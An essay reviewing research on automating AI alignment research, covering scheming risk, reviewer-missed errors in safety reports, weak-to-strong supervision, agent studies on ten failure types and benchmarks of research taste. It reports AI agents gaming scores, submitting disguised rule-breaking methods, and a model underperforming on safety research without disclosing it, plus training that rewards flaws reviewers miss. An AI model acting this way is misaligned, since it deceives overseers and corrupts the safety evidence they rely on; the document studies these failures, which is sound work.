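In 2025 Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that existing models were scheming. He also doubts some researchers' fear that every AI able to do science as well as the best people would scheme. The incidents at Anthropic show that models can do serious harm while pursuing a narrow task. That doesn't require a hidden long-term plan, so the incidents don't settle whether models scheme.

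### Errors that reviewers miss

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis (2026) argues that automating alignment research could end in catastrophe even if no AI schemes. Much alignment research consists of what Bowkis calls "fuzzy tasks", which have no clear standard of success and which people misjudge in systematic ways. Automated researchers could therefore produce a convincing but false argument that a system is safe, and a developer might release the system because of it.

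One reason is that training favours the errors reviewers don't notice. Suppose an AI writes 100 safety reports, and 10 have a serious flaw. Reviewers catch eight of the flawed reports and approve the other 92, about 2% of which are flawed. If developers then reward the AI for getting reports approved, it may learn to write flawed reports that look better. Now reviewers catch only two of the ten and approve 98 reports, about 8% of which are flawed. The approval rate has gone up, which looks like progress, but an approved report is almost four times as likely to be flawed.

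Bowkis adds that AI may make mistakes unlike the human ones that reviewers know to look for, and may rely on arguments that people can't follow. Its errors may also be more alike, because many AI researchers would be copies of the same model or have similar training. If five reviewers each miss a certain flaw 20% of the time, all five will miss it about once in 3,000 cases if their errors are independent, but one time in five if they are copies that always miss the same flaws. Developers could use reviewers from different companies, but those models have probably learned from much of the same text.

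Carlsmith's earlier essay answers part of this. The plan only needs AI as good as the best human experts, so people should be able to follow most of its arguments, especially with help from other AI. Developers can also judge how the research was produced, not just the finished text. For instance, they might study whether the same model answers honestly when they can check its answers. These are reasonable answers to the worry about incomprehensible arguments, but they are weaker against shared errors and the pressure to win approval, which can mislead people even when the work looks simple.

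Safety reports are especially hard to review because much of what matters is the absence of a flaw. People can usually check a flaw that an AI reports, but if it reports none, they can't tell whether it missed one. Researchers could hide known flaws in other reports and count how many the AI finds, but this would measure only its ability to find flaws that somebody had already thought of.

The time people spend on review may also limit how much automation helps. *Automation collapse* argues that if developers validate automated research by testing it, people will still have to establish safety themselves. Carlsmith replies that this needn't delay the research, because people could review it while it continues and step in only when they see a problem. That would save time, but it would make safety depend even more on people noticing the errors that Bowkis expects them to miss.

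Bowkis concludes that developers must train AI to do fuzzy tasks reliably, rather than give up on automated research. This aim is sensible, but it leaves open where the training signal would come from, since the AI's attempts would have to be scored using the same unreliable judgments.

### How many rounds there may be

Carlsmith's plan also needs enough time for its experiments. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, disputes the common assumption that alignment research will speed up as AI becomes more capable. It notes that some forecasters expect most of the work to happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. If each experiment takes a week, there is time for 26 to 52 rounds, where each round can build on the last. If each requires three months of training a new model, there is time for two to four, about as many as a drug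 scientist gets in a career. More AI researchers could run more experiments at the same time, but that wouldn't add rounds.

Some important experiments could be that slow. Carlsmith gives the example of researchers finding that standard pretraining, the first stage of training on huge amounts of general text, tends to produce schemers. They would then have to test other versions of pretraining, which takes an enormous amount of computing. Carlsmith therefore thinks that slowing the development of more capable AI would remain extremely important even if developers automated alignment research.

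Starting earlier would provide more rounds of feedback, and some conceptual claims become testable within a few years. At the beginning of 2024, Hubinger gave a 5% to 10% chance that the first stage of training would by itself cause catastrophic misalignment in sufficiently large models. By late 2025, after developers had trained much larger models without seeing this happen, Hubinger had lowered the estimate to between 1% and 5%. Hubinger was more worried about training AI to pursue goals in the world over long periods, putting the chance of catastrophe from it at 20% to 25%. Developers had by then done too little of this training to provide much evidence either way.

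Researchers could make such forecasts systematically and test them on each new model. Before its release, people and AI agents would predict which faults it would have and which training methods would still work on it, and researchers would score the predictions a few months later. The work of Kutasov and colleagues is a small start, since Anthropic has used their methods in every Claude model beginning with Opus 4.5 and seen improvements. Researchers could score dozens of predictions on one model, although many would be right or wrong for the same reason. They could continue for as long as people, with whatever help they had, could still tell when a model had misbehaved.

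## How well AI does alignment research and judges proposals for it

AI agents have done some alignment research with very little human help. When a program could score their work within hours, they outperformed the human researchers in the same studies. This fits Carlsmith's expectation that AI would take over the checkable research first. Models have done much worse when tested on judging which safety research is worth doing.

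### Supervising a strong model with a weak one

People may one day have to train AI systems whose work they can't judge well. Researchers study this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, with a small model in place of the people and a larger one in place of the superhuman AI. The small model acts as a teacher and shows the larger one what it considers good answers, some of which are wrong. In the worst case, the larger model ends up no better than its teacher. Ideally, it does as well as if every example had been right. The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

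PGR = (strong model's result − teacher's result) ÷ (strong model's best possible result − teacher's result)

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of questions right, and the strong model would get 80% after training on correct answers. If the strong model instead gets 75% after training on the teacher's answers, the PGR is 0.75.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an attempt to raise this number with AI. Two researchers first spent seven days improving four promising methods from earlier work and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five days proposing their own ideas, running experiments and sharing the results on a forum. They reached 0.97 for about $18,000.

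The agents worked about 800 hours in total, whereas two people working eight-hour days for a week would work 112. But each agent-hour cost only $22, so being able to buy that many hours is a real advantage of automation.

The agents' best method also worked on tasks the agents had not practised on, with a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. Their second-best method reached 0.75 in mathematics but made coding worse. Anthropic then tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training system, and found no statistically significant improvement. This was an early trial of a single idea with a simple score, so it doesn't show that such methods can't work on large models. Anthropic concluded that the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the particular models and data they work with.

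Some agents also gamed the score. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. On a task where the model had to predict whether code was correct, an agent found it could run the code against some tests and read off the answer. Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries.

A more basic limitation is that researchers need the correct answers to calculate the PGR, because without them they can't find out how well the strong model could do. Nobody will have those answers for problems that only a superhuman AI can solve, so the agents were optimising a score that nobody could calculate in the situation the experiment imitates.

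### Reducing ten known failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave agents a broader set of problems. They chose ten kinds of misbehaviour, each with several public benchmarks, and asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to train them out of small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Five agents worked on each kind of misbehaviour for up to 48 hours. Every method got about half an hour of training on a single graphics processor.

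The researchers scored a method on each benchmark by how much of the gap it closed between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. They combined the scores for each failure's benchmarks with a geometric mean, which rewards methods that help on all of them. A method that closes 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 20% on another scores 40%, and a method that makes no improvement on one benchmark scores zero, regardless of its other scores.

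| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Under pressure, states things it privately knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request wrapped in a trick | 67% |
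| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information when it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

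Chen and colleagues took more precautions against gaming than most such studies do. The agents never saw any test questions, couldn't copy answers from a stronger model, and had to describe each method in writing before learning its score. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. They also kept one benchmark for each failure hidden from the agents. The model trained with the agents' top method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks.

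The improvements also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and to almost all of the audits, in which the researchers tested the models in simulated conversations. But when the agents worked on one benchmark at a time, the results didn't generalise. Kutasov and colleagues had similar trouble when they trained Claude on dilemmas that closely resembled the test. So the people who assembled several quite different benchmarks for each failure deserve some of the credit for the agents' success.

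A separate monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping random variation would raise its score. In others, it copied a benchmark's format in the training data or disguised a plan that broke the rules. The researchers reported no methods from these 39 attempts as results, although the monitor can't show how much cheating it missed.

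Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with people. They collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on every one. For jailbreaks, the best human idea closed 10% of the gap, while the agents closed 67%. On average, the agents took 6.4 hours to overtake the people.

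The comparison gives the agents an advantage, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, whereas the agents tried about 150 methods on each failure and kept the best. Some of the best method's lead is also luck. If 150 equally good methods each had a random scoring error of about three points, the highest score would on average be about eight points too high. An error of that size can't explain the 57-point lead, but people might have closed much of the gap if they had also had 150 attempts.

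In another comparison, 30 groups of agents each started from one of the human ideas and 30 others chose their own direction. Both sets scored similarly. Chen and colleagues suggest that the agents may no longer need guidance from experienced researchers. A more cautious reading is that the starting idea hardly mattered, because agents could abandon a poor one and try dozens of others within two days.

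They also tested whether a model could help align a more capable successor. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and its best attempt closed 65% of the gap on an audit covering the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. Sonnet 5's result is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but it was optimising for that audit, whereas the released model's training had to cover much more than ten failures.

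### What the score had already decided

In both studies, people made many of the choices that require taste before the agents started. They had decided, for example, that deception was an important failure, defined it as a model saying something it privately knows to be false, and picked benchmarks to measure it. They had also decided which side effects would disqualify a method. An agent that suspected a different and more dangerous kind of deception could not have raised its score by investigating it. frmsaul (2026) makes the same point about all research of this kind in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, arguing that agents can raise a number but people still have to decide which numbers are worth raising.

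The agents didn't need much taste for the remaining choices either, because each attempt took so few resources. They often stuck to familiar ideas. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods were versions of a single published approach. Anthropic suggests that running many experiments might make up for a lack of taste, and might even turn up good ideas that a researcher with excellent taste would have given up on. People still helped by giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point. Without these, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and recovered only about two thirds of the gap instead of nearly all of it.

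Running many experiments can replace research taste only while experiments are quick. If five agents split 150 methods, each agent goes through 30 rounds. At half an hour of training per round, they can finish in a day or two. Those 30 rounds would take seven and a half years if each experiment took three months, and three centuries for a company choosing drug targets, which waits a decade for each result.

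Chen and colleagues expect alignment research to slow because some failures may appear only after an AI agent has worked on a task for days. They suggest training a model to predict whether a method will work, so that researchers can save long experiments for the most promising ideas. Wen and colleagues have already trained a similar predictor for AI research ideas. Another suggestion is to train a model to forecast rare or new failures by having it predict, from earlier generations of AI systems, what went wrong in the next. This is one of the few training signals for alignment taste that come from real outcomes, though each new generation adds only one round of feedback.

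Other evidence suggests that models can choose experiments well, not just try a lot of them. Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested this on eight open-ended problems from AI research. The model being tested designs the experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, carries them out. This keeps programming skill from affecting the comparison. The score is how much less computing a model needs for its experiments than a human expert needs to get an equally good result:

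experimental taste = computing the expert used ÷ computing the model used

Sherburn recruited 24 experts and compared each model with the best expert attempt on each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, meaning it needed less than half as much compute as the best expert attempts, although the 95% range runs from 1.15 to 4.37. The best models' scores have doubled about every three months since December 2025.

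That is rapid progress in an important part of research taste. However, Sherburn's problems come from AI research in general, not safety. Someone else also chose each problem and decided how to score it, so the results don't show whether an AI that experiments efficiently would also choose problems that matter.

### Judging proposals without a score

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell good safety research proposals from bad ones before anyone has carried them out. No program can supply the right answers, so the study used the preferences of experienced researchers, but they often disagree with each other.

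They started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for a four-month fellowship in AI safety. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred what questions might have motivated those proposals, then wrote 135 new proposals in response to 45 such questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the new proposals. Four of them read the three proposals for each question, gave each an overall score from 1 to 5, and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then split into two pairs, discussed disagreements with their partner, and revised their scores.

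To test whether the scores were meaningful, Baig and colleagues checked how often one pair of researchers preferred the same proposal as the other pair. Random guesses would agree 50% of the time.

| Confidence of the researcher | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Discussion may have brought partners' judgments closer together, but it didn't bring them closer to those of the researchers in the other pair. Agreement was clearly better than chance only when a researcher still felt strongly confident after the discussion, which happened in fewer than a fifth of the comparisons.

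Baig and colleagues therefore kept only judgments made with strong confidence after discussion, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. They also compared proposals written for different questions, which gave them many more pairs. No proposal could appear more than ten times. These rules left 92 pairs, drawn from 50 proposals.

They estimated how well people would do on these pairs by taking each proposal's score from a randomly chosen researcher in the other discussion pair. The preferences implied by those scores matched the labels 77% of the time. Most of the 19 models scored close to 50%, and the best, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%.

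With so few pairs, the margin of error for each model is about ten points either way, so Fable 5 may have been guessing or may have been nearly as good as the people. Picking the best of many models also makes a lucky score more likely. If 19 models guessed independently, the chance that at least one would reach 60% is between a third and a half. But Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and it made a similar gain when it had to score proposals one at a time, which suggests some real ability.

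Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. The published percentages imply that it got only about 4 of the other 18 pairs right, when guessing would have given it 9. Such a low score suggests that the model consistently applied a different standard from the researchers'. The researchers and the models had the same instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often focused on it anyway. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on these 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points. Part of the gap between models and people may therefore come from a correctable habit, although 18 pairs are too few to establish this firmly.

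Examples of earlier judgments helped only some models, and the models' explanations often relied on simple rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher tended to like. A model trained on many more such judgments might learn the same kind of rule.

### Capable models and the fairness of the comparison

Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this test, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

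One explanation is that developers can train models on experiments with measurable results, but the judgment models gain doesn't carry over to questions without measurable results. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, one of its creators said it was uncertain how far it would. They expected little transfer even between tests that both lack a clear score, reasoning that models would probably already be much stronger if training on one such test helped with others.

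The test may also be too small to show which models are better. By the usual statistical convention, distinguishing a model that agrees with researchers 70% of the time from one that agrees 60% of the time takes about 350 pairs per model, nearly four times as many as TASTE has.

Readers of *TASTE* also questioned whether the comparison was fair, because the researchers could talk to a colleague and change their minds, while each model judged alone. The creator replied that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposal. Another reader calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and noted that Fable 5 had written little and could not search the web. The reader thought neither had enough resources to form a considered opinion. This objection is reasonable, because people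 usually spend more than ten minutes choosing a four-month project.

### Predicting what researchers did next

Another way to test judgment is to hide part of a good paper and ask a model to fill it in. *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research*, a 2026 blog post, describes such a test on four alignment papers. Each model saw a paper's main finding and could propose up to 64 follow-up experiments. Claude Opus 4.8 then checked whether any proposal matched the experiments reported in the paper.

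| Paper | Hidden experiments | Found by Fable 5 on average | Best average for any model | Found by at least one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Spec Midtraining | 8 | 4.2 | 6.5 | 8 |
| Prefill Awareness | 12 | 6.0 | 8.8 | 10 |
| Alignment Pretraining | 9 | 4.5 | 5.2 | 7 |
| Conditional Misalignment | 7 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2 |

The results varied more between papers than between models. Sonnet 4.6, a smaller and older model, matched or beat Fable 5 on all four papers. Together, the seven models found only two of the seven hidden experiments in the Conditional Misalignment paper, which is about models that misbehave only when triggered by something in the prompt. Five of the seven experiments used the same training technique as the trigger, so the models may have missed one unexpected idea rather than five, although revealing the first experiment on that technique didn't help them much with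 the rest.

A commenter who was developing a similar test found that the post had wrongly reported two models as having memorised a paper. One of those models was released before the paper was. The commenter and the post's writer agreed that memorisation probably didn't explain the results, but the commenter still worried about the small number of papers.

The test measures whether a model can propose the right experiments more than whether it can choose among them. A model can list 64 experiments without identifying the six worth doing, and the other 58 don't lower its score. The researchers' own choices are also only one way to write a good paper, and a different experiment might have been just as convincing.

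Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, ran a much larger test of a similar kind, though not specifically on safety. Six models read the scientific literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four research areas. The researchers compared these proposals with work that scientists published in the same areas in 2026. The models matched the scientists' broad directions but were far behind on concrete approaches. As with citations, a model can score well on this measure by anticipating what a field will do, whether or not the field has chosen well.

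### Checking researchers' judgments against results

All of these tests without a score treat people's choices as the correct answers. Those choices are a proxy, and nobody has measured how well they predict the outcomes of alignment research. The labels in TASTE record which proposals researchers preferred, not which would have produced useful findings.

The low agreement before filtering gives some idea of how weak individual judgments might be. In the bell-curve model, 53% agreement corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09 between two researchers' scores. If each score were the proposal's true quality plus an independent error, a single researcher's ρ would be the square root of 0.09, or about 0.3, which is similar to the ρ for genetic support of a drug target. The true ρ could be close to zero, since 53% is barely above chance, and it would also be lower if the researchers shared mistaken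 assumptions. It could be higher for ordinary proposals, because the tested ones all came from one model and had passed several rounds of filtering, so they may have been unusually alike.

Filtering raised the agreement by removing the hard cases. In the remaining pairs, a researcher felt sure and saw a large difference in quality. A research manager can probably reject obviously weak proposals already and needs more help choosing between several good ones. A model could match the 77% on the filtered pairs and still be useless for these close decisions. TASTE's method couldn't easily test a model on them either, because the researchers themselves agreed only slightly more often than chance.

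Agreement can also rise without making judgments more accurate. Baig and colleagues analysed the recorded discussions and attributed 17% of disagreements to one researcher misreading the proposal and 9% to one not knowing about earlier work. Discussion can correct those errors. But 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from giving different weights to importance, novelty and ease. Two researchers may settle a factual disagreement because one argues more confidently, although only an experiment could show who is right.

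There is some reason to doubt that experts would do well if someone checked their judgments. In the study by Wen and colleagues, experts did no better than guessing when they predicted which of two AI research ideas had worked better, although the pairs were chosen to be hard.

Researchers could test the labels directly by carrying out some of the proposals. If the preferred proposal turned out better 77% of the time, about 25 pairs would be enough to distinguish that from guessing. The human-written proposals that served as examples were for one or two people working for four months, with up to $15,000 a month for computing. At that scale, the 50 projects would need up to $3 million of computing and 200 to 400 months of researchers' time. That is a lot for one benchmark, but far less than a typical large drug trial costs, and the teams could work at the same time.

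AI agents could make the study cheaper, but their failure to make an idea work would be weak evidence against it. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested gave up on reasonable hypotheses after a few small experiments. OpenAI also found in November 2026 that one of its models had underperformed on some safety research without disclosing it, which makes a model's results less reliable evidence of whether an idea was good. frmsaul argues that a broad benchmark for safety research could help detect such underperformance, although someone would first have to decide what good safety research is.

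Human teams would avoid that problem, and they could report within a year which proposals had led to useful findings about today's models. Developers could then train models on those results as well as on researchers' opinions. The projects would still not show which findings will matter for superintelligence, so researchers would have to judge that part of the score themselves.
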